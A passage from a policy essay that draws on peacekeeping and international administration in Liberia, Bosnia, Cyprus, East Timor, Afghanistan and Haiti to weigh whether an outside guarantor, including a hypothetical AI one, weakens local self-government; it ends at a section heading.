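Under outside enforcement, the Colombian villagers lost some of their restraint and gained little. In Liberia, such enforcement seems to have moved people from one set of institutions to another.

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, and a United Nations mission stayed until 2018, with more than 14,600 personnel at its peak. After the war, Liberians who had suffered a crime could go to the police and the courts, but many preferred chiefs, elders or other local figures. Some of these figures used methods the state had banned, such as trial by ordeal, in which a suspect might have to swallow poison to prove their innocence.

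In *International Intervention and the Rule of Law after Civil War* (2019), Robert Blair asked whether peacekeepers changed where people took their disputes. He used a survey and a list experiment, a method for asking about things people may not want to admit. Half the respondents hear a list of harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half hear the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people the sensitive statement applies to, without anyone having to say whether it applies to them.

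Blair found that people with more exposure to the mission relied more on the state, and less on other authorities, for the most serious crimes and violence. Chiefs and elders also made more use of legal ways to resolve disputes and less use of illegal ones. Peacekeepers might have gone to places where people already trusted the state, so Blair also studied what happened when the UN moved personnel within Liberia after attackers killed seven peacekeepers across the border in Côte d'Ivoire. The reasons for those moves had little to do with how Liberian villagers settled disputes. This analysis found effects in the same direction, and they were still visible two years later, even in communities that reported no further contact with peacekeepers.

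A study of the chiefs alone would have shown crowding out, because they lost their most serious cases, while a study of the courts would have shown crowding in. A society can lose one way of settling disputes and still be able to settle them. Liberians were still judging Liberians, and some had moved from a forum that might use trial by poison to one that had to hear evidence. The change may still be a real loss for villages whose elders were good at reconciling neighbours, since a distant court can convict a thief without repairing the relationship.

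The effect on human institutions depends largely on who hears the disputes. The peacekeepers encouraged Liberians to use the national police and courts, so other Liberians got the practice in settling disputes. An AI guarantor that told people to take their disputes to a human court might have a similar effect. If it heard the cases itself, both elders and judges would get less practice, and no human institution would get more.

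People can take their cases to an institution without trusting it. *Trust the hand that protects you* (Di Salvatore, 2022) examines whether the UN mission made Liberians think better or worse of their own government. Peacekeepers might help a government do its job, but their presence might also show that it couldn't manage alone. Di Salvatore combined surveys from 2008, 2012 and 2015 with records of where the UN had stationed its troops. People in counties that had hosted troops had a 57% chance of trusting the president, compared with 37% elsewhere. For the police, the figures were 30% and 24%.

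Trust in traditional leaders, by contrast, was lower in counties that had hosted troops, at 14% compared with 66% elsewhere. This gap would fit Blair's account of people turning from chiefs to the state, but it depends on sorting people's answers into "trust" and "don't trust". When Di Salvatore used the full four-point scale instead, the presence of troops was associated with more trust in traditional leaders. Her findings for the president and the police held under both measures.

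The benefit to the president seemed to wear off as the mission went on. After ten years of deployment, people were about 15 percentage points less likely to trust the president. A long stay may make a government look helpless. But deployments also grew longer from one survey to the next, and trust in the president fell sharply across the country by 2015, after the Ebola epidemic, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the length of the mission. Also, nobody ran the survey before the peacekeepers came, and the UN may have chosen counties where people already trusted the government more.

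Di Salvatore found little sign that people gave the UN credit at their own government's expense. In the 2008 survey, people who thought the UN had helped Liberia a lot were more likely to trust the president and the police, though the estimates are imprecise. Violence in a county after the troops arrived was associated with less trust in the president but more in the police, perhaps because people saw officers responding alongside the UN. She also cites an experiment that Blair and two colleagues ran with the Liberian National Police. People learned more about the police and some crimes fell, but trust in the police did not necessarily rise.

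## Whether leaders stop bargaining while outsiders keep order

Liberian villagers could take a dispute to a chief or a judge, and most presumably wanted it settled. Political leaders may prefer to leave a dispute unsettled, because compromise often loses them votes. A guarantor that prevents war makes it safer for them to refuse compromise. If the guarantor can also pass laws, a leader may get a necessary but unpopular reform without voting for it. Outsiders had the power to govern in Bosnia, but in Cyprus they mostly kept the two sides apart.

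### Bosnia's High Representative

The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. The Dayton agreement, which ended it, kept Bosnia as one country but divided it into two largely self-governing "entities". These are Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) or Croats. NATO troops kept the peace. A foreign diplomat, the High Representative, was to help the parties carry out the civilian terms, and reported to the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations.

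At first the High Representative could only persuade. Wartime leaders obstructed the new institutions, and refugees who tried to go home were blocked. In May 1997 the council authorised the office to stop broadcasts that incited violence. Peacekeepers seized the Bosnian Serb television transmitters, and the High Representative demanded that the station's board resign. This worked so well that in December 1997, at a meeting in Bonn, the council gave the office the power to impose laws and dismiss officials. Officials dismissed under these "Bonn powers" had no independent body to appeal to.

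Knaus and Martin (2003), in *Travails of the European Raj*, counted 31 uses of the Bonn powers in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002. The University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix gives 29 for 1998, in *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, and 90 for 1999. By the end of 2002 the Office of the High Representative (OHR) had dismissed more than a hundred people. High Representative Paddy Ashdown dismissed 60 elected politicians in one day in June 2004, according to the Belfer Center. The OHR lifted one man's ban in August 2014, nearly fifteen years after imposing it. According to BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), which argues against the powers, the OHR also decreed 105 amendments to the two entities' constitutions.

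Knaus and Martin of the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, compared this to British rule in India. They argued that a power meant for emergencies had become an ordinary way of governing, and that whenever the office solved one problem, it found another that required its presence. The office first used the power against threats to the peace, but by 2003 it was citing slow tax collection and excessive regulation of business to justify using it.

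The courts are one of their examples. In 2000 the office began a review in which citizens could report corrupt or biased judges. Investigators needed proof, and only six judges and prosecutors nationwide lost their jobs. The office then ordered every judge and prosecutor to resign and reapply, including those who had been promised life tenure in an earlier review. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, objected, asking what anyone could expect of local politicians if the outsiders broke their own principles when things got difficult.

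The best evidence that the powers changed politicians' behaviour comes from the aftermath of the November 2000 election. The vote brought to power a non-nationalist coalition, the Alliance for Change, which Western governments had openly supported. The day after the vote, the High Representative imposed ten laws, ranging from the court system to weights and measures. Key parties in the Alliance then said they would form a government only if his office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic questions. One party put in writing that it would join only if the office punished anyone who obstructed change. A senior official there complained in an email that local parties were trying to use the office against their opponents.

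These politicians had found someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions, and they could have started making such decisions themselves once that person left. This looks more like free-riding than losing the ability to govern. Some of them also resented the arrangement. Zlatko Lagumdžija, who headed the state government in 2001, protested that his ministers were taking the blame when international organisations failed. He asked for clear criteria for when Bosnia would count as a normal country, but by 2003 nobody had supplied any.

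Ashdown thought he was giving politicians a reason to act when he told parliament in December 2002, "The more you reform, the less I will have to." But his own office had written the reform programme, which contained ten pledges and 69 commitments. If deputies didn't pass it, he could impose it, so they got little practice at deciding what the country needed.

The comparison with India angered many people in Sarajevo. Braithwaite, then Ashdown's director of communications, called it "preposterous" in *Letter to the Guardian* and pointed out that the war had left the country's institutions in ruins. In *What I Learned in Bosnia*, Ashdown thought the outsiders had been too eager to hold elections and that this had slowed the fight against organised crime and corruption. Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, took the lack of protest as a sign that most Bosnians tacitly agreed with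 the imposed laws and dismissals. Perhaps they did, but people also stay quiet when they think protest is useless, and Mill expected this silence from the subjects of a good despot.

### The vetoes in Bosnia's constitution

A stronger reply from defenders of the High Representative is that Bosnia's constitution would produce deadlock with or without foreigners. The lower house of the state parliament has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. A bill fails if two thirds of the members from either entity vote against it, so ten members from Republika Srpska can block a law that the other 32 support. In the upper house, Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs have five delegates each. Any three delegates from one group can declare that a bill threatens their people's vital interests, and the bill then needs a majority in all three groups. The country also has three presidents, one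 from each group, and any of them can start a similar procedure.

People had just fought a war, and these vetoes reassured them that nobody would outvote them. The vetoes also let politicians win support by blocking the other groups' proposals.

Bosnia's deadlock continued after the outsiders stepped back, which is evidence against the view that outside rule caused it. Schwarz-Schilling, in *Bosnia Run by the Bosnians*, recalled that when he became High Representative in 2006 he believed the "quasi-protectorate" was no longer viable. Within three months, a package of constitutional reforms fell two votes short in the lower house. From 2011 until 2021, Valentin Inzko, a later High Representative, hardly used his powers to impose new laws. Politicians took more than a year to form a state government after both the 2010 and 2018 elections. In the Federation, the government that took office in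 2015 stayed until 2023 because the parties couldn't agree on a replacement.

This suggests that the vetoes mattered more than the Bonn powers, but the evidence can't fully separate their effects because the powers remained in place throughout. The Federation got its new government in 2023 only after the High Representative changed the rules for appointing one. A party that expected him to eventually step in had less reason to compromise. The vetoes let politicians block agreement, and the presence of outsiders may help explain why those politicians faced so few consequences for continuing to do so.

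Bosnian leaders made some difficult deals even when outsiders were most active. In 2005 they agreed to merge the armies that had fought each other in the war, under heavy pressure from Ashdown's office and with a NATO partnership as the reward. Outside pressure can therefore produce bargains as well as replace them, at least when local politicians have to vote for the result and gain something from it.

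### The dispute over the next High Representative

By 2026 the outsiders were deadlocked too. Christian Schmidt, the German politician who had held the post since 2021, resigned in May. *US-Diplomat soll in Bosnien Machtvakuum verhindern* (Tageblatt, 2026) reported that he did so under pressure from the United States. In June, *Europa stellt sich in Bosnien-Politik gegen Trump* (Rathfelder, 2026) reported that Paris, Berlin and London had rejected Washington's preferred successor, and that the United States was threatening consequences.

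On 30 June another attempt to choose a successor failed. The council's steering board instead made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative until 14 July at the latest (Mavrak, 2026, *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a*). On 2 July, Jerković warned the leaders of Republika Srpska that they were celebrating too soon, because the office still existed and its past decisions remained in force (2026, *PIC traga za novim imenom, ko će u fotelju Christiana Schmidta?*).

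Foreign governments had urged Bosnians to compromise for thirty years, but they could not agree among themselves on who should be High Representative. Local parties could reasonably wait to see who got the job, since a High Representative close to Washington might treat them differently from one close to Berlin. One solution would be to appoint a last High Representative with a single task and a firm deadline. Politicians would then know when they would have to manage alone, but they might not believe the date, because in 2006 the council decided to close the office the following year and then changed its mind.

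An AI guarantor's post would not fall vacant through a resignation, but its founders could still disagree about changing its duties. If the United States and China had to agree on every amendment, leaders elsewhere might put off their own decisions while they waited for the result.

### Cyprus

Bosnia's High Representative resembles a broad guarantor, while the United Nations force in Cyprus is much closer to a narrow one. The force arrived in March 1964, after fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots broke up the government they had shared since independence. It did not prevent the war of 1974, when Greece's military rulers backed a coup on the island and Turkey invaded and occupied the north. Since then, UN troops have patrolled a buffer zone between the two communities and the conflict has killed very few people, but the two sides have not reached a settlement.

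The leaders of Cyprus's Greek and Turkish communities have not stopped negotiating. They agreed on the outline of a federation in the late 1970s and have held many rounds of talks since. In 2004 both communities voted on a detailed UN plan for reunification. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots accepted it, but about 76% of Greek Cypriots rejected it. Another serious attempt failed in Switzerland in 2017. Cypriot diplomats have probably had more practice at peace talks than almost anyone, but they have lacked a strong enough reason to accept the terms on offer.

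The peacekeepers may be only a small part of the explanation. Cyprus was going to join the European Union a week after the 2004 vote whatever the result, so Greek Cypriots risked little by voting no. Turkey keeps tens of thousands of soldiers in the north, while the UN has fewer than a thousand troops on the island, so Turkish forces do more than the UN to discourage another war. Without the peacekeepers, the island might well be as quiet and as divided as it is now.

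Cypriots still govern themselves in other ways despite the stalemate. Both communities hold competitive elections, and Turkish Cypriots voted out their leader in October 2025. The north depends heavily on Turkey, the only country that recognises it as a state, but that dependence has little to do with the peacekeepers. Courts, schools and ministries can keep working even when leaders leave their country's biggest dispute unresolved for fifty years.

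### Whether peacekeepers make talks less likely

Greig and Diehl (2005), in *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, asked whether Cyprus is typical and saw good reasons to expect either answer. A ceasefire lets tempers cool, makes it easier for leaders to talk to the enemy, and lets them think beyond the next battle. But fighting also shows each side how strong the other is, and peacekeepers interrupt that flow of information. Fearon argued that enemies who disagree about each other's strength may be unable to agree on terms.

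The political scientist William Zartman argued that enemies look for a way out when they see that neither can win and that continuing to fight hurts them both. Peacekeepers reduce that pain and remove the time pressure that often produces deals. UN mandates usually run for six months, but the Security Council regularly renews them.

Greig and Diehl tested these ideas on 48 "enduring rivalries", pairs of states that had at least six military disputes over twenty years or more, and on 150 civil wars. The data covered 1946 to 1996 for the rivalries and 1946 to 1999 for the civil wars. For each month, they recorded whether UN peacekeepers were present, whether the two sides negotiated directly or through a mediator, and whether the talks settled anything. They did not count a new ceasefire as success, because peacekeepers were supposed to be maintaining one already.

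Among rival states, mediation and direct negotiation were both rarer when peacekeepers were present. Mediation took place in about 1.5% of all months, and direct negotiation in about 1.8%. At those rates, the estimates imply that peacekeepers cut the chance of mediation by between half and three quarters, and of direct negotiation by roughly half. When the two sides did negotiate directly, the presence of peacekeepers reduced the chance of a full settlement more than any other factor in the analysis. The estimated effect would lower a 20% chance to about 1%. In mediated talks, it would lower the same chance to about 6%, though that estimate is less certain. The drop may be smaller with mediation because mediators can tell each side something about the other's strength.

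The results were much weaker in civil wars, where peacekeepers had no consistent effect on whether the two sides talked or whether the talks succeeded. This limit matters because Bosnia, Liberia and nearly all of Walter's evidence involve civil wars. But the night watchman would mainly deal with disputes between states, where Greig and Diehl did find damage to negotiations.

Greig and Diehl also found that talks became even rarer when a ceasefire collapsed despite the peacekeepers. This fits none of their theories. If fighting provides information and makes both sides eager for a deal, talks should have picked up. They suggest that everyone involved loses faith in diplomacy. A simpler possibility is that some conflicts are so bitter that both peacekeeping and diplomacy fail.

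This selection problem affects the whole question, because the UN doesn't send troops at random. Suppose there are twenty conflicts. Ten are hard, with a 10% chance of a settlement, and ten are easier, with a 40% chance. The UN sends troops to eight of the hard ones and two of the easier ones. Even if the troops make no difference, the conflicts with peacekeepers will have an average settlement chance of 16%, compared with 34% for the rest, so peacekeepers would appear to roughly halve the chance of a settlement.

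Greig and Diehl guarded against some of this by comparing only long and dangerous rivalries and by allowing for how severe past disputes had been. They also included rivalries that had peacekeepers for only part of their duration. But their main statistical correction deals with which conflicts attract talks, not which attract peacekeepers. Only ten rivalries had a UN force at any point, so a few cases strongly influence the results. One was between Egypt and Israel, which signed a full peace treaty in 1979, after American mediation, while UN troops were still in Sinai.

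### Later tests

Hinkkainen Elliott, Polo and Reyes (2020), in *Making Peace or Preventing It?*, studied African civil wars between 1989 and 2009, when UN missions were larger and often arrived during the fighting. They measured the number of troops each month rather than only whether peacekeepers were present. To address selection, they compared conflicts that were similar in violence, rebel strength and other respects. They also used the fact that the UN is more likely to send troops to wars with child soldiers, whose presence has no obvious effect on whether the two sides talk.

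More UN troops in one month made talks less likely in the next, except when the rebels used terrorism. Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues argue that peacekeepers separated the armies and made it harder for governments to retaliate, but couldn't stop bombings. Governments then negotiated because they were suffering losses they couldn't inflict in return. This fits the idea that leaders bargain under pressure, so a guarantor that could also stop the bombings might remove the last reason to talk.

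The study counted open, formal meetings but not secret ones, so it may have missed some of the most serious bargaining. Peacekeepers did not end negotiation altogether. Of the 15 government-rebel pairs in the data where UN troops were present, 13 held talks at some point.

Other researchers have found that peacekeepers help. In *Cut Short?* (2019), Kathman and Benson found that larger deployments shortened the time it took civil wars to reach a negotiated end. In *The effectiveness of mediation and peacekeeping for ending conflict* (2022), Clayton and Dorussen found no evidence that peacekeeping ends wars by itself, but they found that since the Cold War, ambitious missions that try to transform a country have made mediation more effective at stopping civil wars. In *The UN at the peacemaking-peacebuilding nexus* (2013), Beardsley found that active UN involvement during a conflict can promote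 long-term stability if it comes with peacekeeping, while condemnations do little.

The studies measure different outcomes, so they can't all be compared directly. For example, talks could become less frequent and still lead to a deal sooner if leaders stopped holding meetings only for show. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the hope that calm will produce a settlement unless someone also mediates. A guarantor that stopped the fighting but left diplomacy alone would be omitting the part that seems to contribute more to a settlement.

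Whether protection comes before or after a peace deal may matter as much as the amount of protection. Greig and Diehl accept that the prospect of peacekeepers could help enemies reach agreement, as Walter found in civil wars, because leaders have to sign a deal to get the protection. The night watchman would protect every state from the start, whether or not that state had settled its disputes.

### Why trusteeships fail

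Bosnia under the Bonn powers came close to a trusteeship, in which outsiders hold final authority over a territory until its people can take over. Lake and Fariss (2014), in *Why International Trusteeship Fails*, compared countries under trusteeship with similar countries that were not. They found no evidence that trusteeship made states better at providing public services. Because trusteeship is expensive and intrusive, this lack of evident improvement counts against it, even though the finding does not show that trusteeship makes states worse.

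Lake argues in *The Statebuilder's Dilemma* that building a state in a distant country is expensive, so a government willing to pay for it usually wants something in return, such as a military base, a reliable ally or fewer refugees. It therefore promotes local leaders who will deliver. If most people in the country want something else, those leaders lose support at home every time they please their sponsor. They then need more outside help to stay in power, which loses them still more support. Lake's exceptions are West Germany and Japan after 1945, where the occupiers and the public wanted much the same things.

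Milorad Dodik's career in Bosnia fits this well. He became prime minister of Republika Srpska in 1998 as the moderate whom Western governments preferred, and lost an election for its presidency in 2000. He later had far more success as a nationalist who defied the High Representative, until a court barred him from politics in 2025 for that defiance. Voters had several reasons to like the later Dodik, but loyalty to the outsiders had clearly not been a winning strategy.

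*Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* offers a rival explanation in which foreigners succeed only where a capable state already exists. They rely on existing structures instead of bringing new ways of governing. West Germany and Japan, which had experienced officials and a long history of effective government, support both this explanation and Lake's. Krasner and Risse (2014), in *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision*, emphasise whether people see the outsiders as legitimate, how complex the task is, and how well the effort is organised. By that standard, stopping an invasion should be easier than building a court system, because it doesn't require thousands of local people to change how they work.

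### A guarantor with no interests of its own

Lake's argument depends on outsiders having interests of their own. A guarantor AI that needed no bases, allies or trade would have no reason to prefer an obedient minister to a popular one. If it could stop an invasion without local help, it would not need loyal leaders. A narrow guarantor might therefore avoid the conflict between loyalty and legitimacy that weakens human trustees. This would hold only if its duties favoured no one, and the governments most likely to write those duties have their own interests. An exception for Taiwan, for example, would build China's interests into the design, even if the AI applied it impartially.

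Local politicians would still have their own interests. The Alliance for Change parties wanted someone else to make unpopular decisions and punish their opponents, and a neutral High Representative would have suited them just as well. Neutrality might have made the problem worse, because politicians can more easily avoid responsibility by deferring to a ruling that voters consider fair. If governments could ask an AI guarantor to decide their disputes, some would do so to avoid explaining a compromise at home. A guarantor that only stopped wars would issue no such rulings, but governments could still leave their disputes unresolved, as in Cyprus.

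Organisations can also develop interests that their founders never gave them. Knaus and Martin thought the High Representative's office behaved like any other public body, avoiding blame, putting off hard decisions and finding reasons to continue. They wanted emergency powers to depend on facts that anyone could verify, and they wanted someone other than the holder to check that the limits were kept. Their examples of a sufficient emergency were armed paramilitaries and invasion by a neighbouring state, and dealing with such threats is close to the night watchman's main duty. The Bonn powers had no such limit, and the High Representative alone decided what counted as a threat to the peace.

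## What happens to institutions when the guarantor leaves

Bosnia has had a High Representative for three decades, so nobody knows how its politicians would manage without one. Guarantors have left other countries, but the results are easy to misread. Countries that have had one civil war often have another, whether or not peacekeepers ever came, so a return to war after peacekeepers leave doesn't by itself show that they had made the country dependent on them.

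### How often peace fails anyway

*Why peace endures* (Caplan and Hoeffler, 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 later relapsed into armed conflict. Caplan and Hoeffler also followed 205 periods of peace that began in 1990 or later, and counted a period as over if fighting resumed and killed at least 25 people in a year. About a third ended within five years, and half within twelve.

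Of the 91 periods of peace that ended within twelve years, 74 ended between the third and sixth years, so the number of relapses to expect after an exit depends on how long the peace had already lasted. The following table, calculated from Caplan and Hoeffler's figures, shows the share of countries that would relapse even if the guarantor's departure made no difference.

| When the guarantor leaves | Chance of relapse in the next five years |
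|---|---|
| After 2 years of peace | 40% |
| After 5 years of peace | 20% |
| After 7 years of peace | 16% |

A guarantor that leaves early will look worse than one that leaves late, even if neither affected the outcome. Peacekeepers who stay until the most dangerous years are over may get credit for building a stable state that would have been stable without them.

The small number of missions makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 missions each leave after five years of peace. At the base rate, we would expect four of the countries to relapse in the next five years, but chance alone would produce six or more relapses about one time in five. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only at eight relapses, twice the expected number. Caplan's *Assessing the (Post-Exit) Legacies of Peacekeeping Operations* counts fewer than 30 UN missions with broad civilian and military tasks that have closed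 since 1990.

Caplan and Hoeffler also tested whether a UN mission leaves lasting protection, as a vaccine does. They compared countries that had a mission at any point during the peace with countries that never did, and found no clear difference in how long peace lasted. But only 34 of the 205 periods of peace had a mission, and their estimate is compatible with either no reduction in the risk of renewed conflict or a moderate one.

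After a negotiated settlement, missions did seem to help while they were present. Without peacekeepers, a negotiated peace was 2.7 times as likely to break down in any given year as a peace that followed a military victory. With peacekeepers, it was 44% less likely to. This fits Walter's finding that guarantees help enemies carry out a deal, though it rests on only 20 cases. If the help ends when the troops leave, a negotiated peace could become more fragile then, even if no institution has decayed.

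### Governments in the ten years after a mission

A country can avoid returning to war while its courts and elections get worse, and until recently few researchers studied this. After Exit, a project led from Oxford, tried to fill that gap. Its *About the project* describes surveys in Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and Haiti, interviews with officials, and the collection of data on every country that UN peacekeepers have left.

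The statistical part of *What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?* (Meiske and Ruggeri, 2023) covers every UN mission of more than 1,000 troops that was sent to a conflict within a state and had closed since the end of the Cold War. It counts missions that directly followed one another as one. It uses an interrupted time series, which compares each country with its own past, to estimate how an indicator changed during the mission, whether it jumped in the year of withdrawal, and how it changed over the next ten years.

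| Indicator | During the mission | Year of withdrawal | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy scores, free and fair elections | Up | No change | Down |
| Civil liberties, women's rights, freedom from torture and political killing | Up | Up | Down |
| Education, trade | Up | Up | Down |
| Government spending | Up | No change | Down |
| State authority, size of the armed forces | Up | No change | No change |
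| Armed conflict | Down | No change | No change |
| GDP, farm output | Up | Down | Up |
| Corruption, rule of law | No change | No change | No change |

This result only partly supports the fear of atrophy. A government that had lost the ability to govern would presumably lose control of the country, but state authority and the level of conflict both held steady after the missions left. The political indicators that fell depend largely on rulers' choices, and stealing an election takes at least as much skill as running a fair one. Leaders may have found that they could get away with more once the foreign observers and soldiers had gone.

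People whose rulers rig elections lose some of their self-governance whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on it. Officials who have lost a skill have to be taught it again, whereas if leaders have lost a restraint, citizens, courts or foreign governments have to restrain them instead. The falls in education and government spending may have a third cause, because foreign money often leaves when a mission does.

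Corruption and the rule of law did not improve even during the missions, so the peacekeepers could hardly have left behind honest courts that later decayed.

Meiske and Ruggeri report only the direction of each change, so a slight decline in democracy looks the same as a collapse. They also did not compare these countries with similar ones that never had a mission. Democracy has declined across much of the world since the mid-2000s, so some of the decline in these countries might have happened anyway. Many of the countries also weren't left alone, since 42% of the UN missions that closed between 1947 and 2018 gave way to another operation by the UN or another organisation.

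An earlier study, Di Salvatore and Ruggeri's *UN Peace Operations Withdrawals and State Capacity*, had more encouraging results. It plotted averages for at most 16 missions, from five years before the troops arrived to five years after they left. The countries had mostly become more democratic, they controlled more of their territory, and fewer infants died. Growth in GDP was less clear. The researchers warned against inferring cause and effect from the graphs, because countries varied widely and infant mortality was falling across the developing world anyway.

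The two results can both be true. A country might score 20 out of 100 for democracy before a mission, reach 50 while the troops are there and slip to 42 over the five years after they leave. It would then have gained 22 points overall but declined since the withdrawal. The overall gain is more relevant to whether the country is better off for having had a guarantor, provided that the gain would not have happened anyway. The decline matters more to someone deciding how and when the guarantor should leave.

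### Violence after the troops go

National averages can also hide what happens in towns where peacekeepers were based. *(UN-)Protected Elections* (Kissling and Smidt, 2023) examined provinces and similar regions in every African country that hosted a UN mission between 2001 and 2017. The researchers expected troop cuts around election time to cause electoral violence, because politicians who wanted to intimidate voters would face less risk. They thought the effect would be brief, since local police or the remaining peacekeepers would adapt.

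The prediction that electoral violence would increase after local troop cuts was wrong, but political violence overall rose sharply. Perhaps rebels or militias, rather than candidates, took advantage of the cuts.

In the squares of Africa that Zeng compared, the long-run rise in deaths appeared eight to ten years after the troops first arrived and came mainly from fighting that involved governments. Night-time lights also dimmed as the missions withdrew, which suggests that local economies shrank.

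This is weaker evidence about exit than it may seem, because Zeng counted years from the peacekeepers' arrival, not their departure. Some squares had lost their troops long before the tenth year and others still had them, so part of the increase may reflect missions that stayed but could not cope. The UN also had to send troops back to 80 of the 516 squares it had occupied, after an average absence of about five years. Half of those 80 were in Liberia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two countries with recurring wars.

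Meiske and Ruggeri's finding that conflict held steady doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies. A province can have a violent few months without changing its country's ten-year trend, and the number of deaths can rise while the number of places with fighting falls. Together, the studies suggest that withdrawal is a risky time, particularly near the old bases, but most countries don't collapse.

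### Three explanations for failure

When a state does fail after its protector leaves, people tend to say that it had become dependent. This could mean at least three things:

- **Its capacity decayed.** Local people once did the work themselves, lost the ability while outsiders did it for them, and could not recover it in time.
- **Its capacity was never built.** Outsiders did the work from the start, or set up institutions that needed their help to function.
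- **The conflict was never settled.** The outsiders had been holding apart people who still wanted to fight, and institutions that could have governed a country at peace could not survive the war.

Only decay supports Mill's and Michael Taylor's fear that people would lose abilities they already had. Showing decay requires evidence that the country could do the work before the guarantor came, and such evidence is rare in countries coming out of a war. If capacity was never built, the guarantor may have wasted its time without making anyone less capable. A war between the same enemies over the same issues would suggest that the guarantor had postponed the fighting, as intended.

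The explanations can overlap. For instance, a government in an unsettled conflict has good reason to avoid building a strong army if it thinks the army might join the other side.

### Liberia and East Timor

Peacekeepers have left Liberia twice. A small UN observer mission left in 1997 after the former warlord Charles Taylor won a presidential election. He kept control of the security forces, his rivals took up arms again, and the country was back at war within two years. The next mission arrived in 2003 and stayed for fifteen years. It reduced its troops over a decade and handed responsibility for security to the Liberians about two years before it closed in March 2018. During those two years, foreign soldiers were still in the country to help if the police failed.

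Liberia passed its hardest test since then in 2023, when President George Weah lost re-election by about one percentage point and conceded. His supporters had less reason to fear losing than Liberians had in the 1990s, because no armed faction was waiting to take over.

The economy did much worse. Gledhill and Karim (2024), in *Boon, Bane, or Business as Usual*, surveyed 1,325 people in the capital, Monrovia, in early 2020 and found that 71% said their household's finances had worsened since the mission left, while 9% said they had improved. At its peak the mission had spent more than $800 million a year, several times the Liberian government's own budget. It had employed drivers and translators, and its staff had rented houses and eaten in restaurants. A UN employee told the researchers that 40 to 45% of the mission's former Liberian staff were out of work in mid-2019.

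People who had depended on the mission's money in more ways were more likely to report a decline. Second jobs, savings and help from relatives or charities reduced the harm, although not every kind of dependence or protection made a difference when Gledhill and Karim examined them separately. Inflation reached about 27% in 2019, and the departure of people who spent US dollars probably contributed. But the economy had not fully recovered from the Ebola epidemic and a fall in commodity prices, and a new government had just taken office, so the survey can't show how much of the damage the exit caused.

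This is dependence on a customer, which is different from losing the ability to govern. It could still weaken institutions, because a government has less money for judges and police during a recession.

East Timor's institutions did fail at first. Indonesia had ruled the territory since 1975, and Indonesians held most senior posts. They left in 1999, when the Timorese voted for independence and militias burned much of the country. UN officials then governed with full powers until independence in 2002. The last peacekeeping troops left in 2005.

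The following spring, the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of its army. They had gone on strike, complaining that commanders from the east discriminated against westerners. The police in the capital, Dili, also broke up over regional divisions, and soldiers and police officers began shooting at each other. The crisis killed 38 people and drove 150,000 from their homes. Caplan and Hoeffler note that the standard data on armed conflict leave it out, perhaps because the government's opponents weren't a formal organisation. Statistics on relapse into conflict can therefore miss the collapse of institutions the UN had just built.

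The government asked for help, and Australian troops arrived within days. A new UN mission stayed until the end of 2012. Since then, East Timor has held several competitive elections and changed governments peacefully.

Caplan quotes one UN official who called the original mission an "undeniable success" and another who called the result a "failed state". Both wrote before the crisis, and events partly supported both views. The Timorese had hardly any experience of running a state when the UN took over, so its administrators had little to erode. But the UN left behind an army and a police force with rival loyalties, and it had not settled the quarrel between them.

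The changes by 2012 were partly in training and partly in politics. Income from oil and gas paid for pensions for veterans, compensation for the dismissed soldiers and grants to families who had lost their homes. In 2015 Prime Minister Xanana Gusmão gave up his post to a member of the main rival party. The Timorese did manage to govern themselves after total rule by outsiders, but they needed a second period of protection before they could.

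### Afghanistan and Haiti

On 6 August 2021, the Taliban captured the first of a series of provincial capitals. Nine days later they entered Kabul. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion over two decades on Afghan security forces that had about 300,000 members on paper, though many of them did not exist.

The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction later concluded that the most important cause of the collapse was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors. The United States had modelled the Afghan forces on its own, so they needed air support to fight and contractors to keep the aircraft flying. American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, after the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave. When the contractors then left, the Afghans had to ground much of their fleet. The US military had not expected the Afghan air force to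 manage by itself until at least 2030.

Part of the problem was that nobody had ever built the capacity, but helicopter maintenance is closer to a case of decay. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their Russian-designed Mi-17 helicopters, which they had known for decades. The United States replaced many of these with Black Hawks, which were better machines but depended on foreign contractors, so the Afghans became less able to keep their own aircraft flying. The same thing could happen under any guarantor whose methods are too advanced for the people it helps.

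The war was also still undecided when the United States negotiated its exit with the Taliban and left the Afghan government out of the talks. This led many Afghan soldiers to expect their government to lose. They didn't want to be the last to die for it, so many units surrendered after little or no fighting. An army can lose its will to fight within weeks, even if its soldiers keep their skills.

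UN troops came to Haiti in 2004, after an armed revolt drove out President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. They had no peace treaty to enforce, and there was no rebel army outside the capital. They fought the gangs that controlled parts of Port-au-Prince and trained the police, who had been the country's main security force since Aristide disbanded the army in 1995. In 2010 an earthquake killed perhaps 200,000 people and destroyed nearly every ministry building. The troops left in 2017, and a smaller police mission closed two years later.

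Gangs soon took back what they had lost and much more. Gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. The last senators' terms ran out in January 2023, leaving Haiti with no elected national officials. A new foreign force, led by Kenya, began to arrive in June 2024.

The police had grown a great deal under the UN, to about 15,000 officers, but that was still very few for a country of 11 million. Hundreds later quit each year, many of them to emigrate. Much of Haiti's loss of capacity therefore came after the guarantor left, when police work became more dangerous. Haitian politicians and business owners had also paid gangs for votes and protection for years, and neither the troops nor the police trainers ended this. Foreign peacekeepers had also come and gone in the 1990s, so this was at least the second exit to leave the same problems behind.

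### What separated the four

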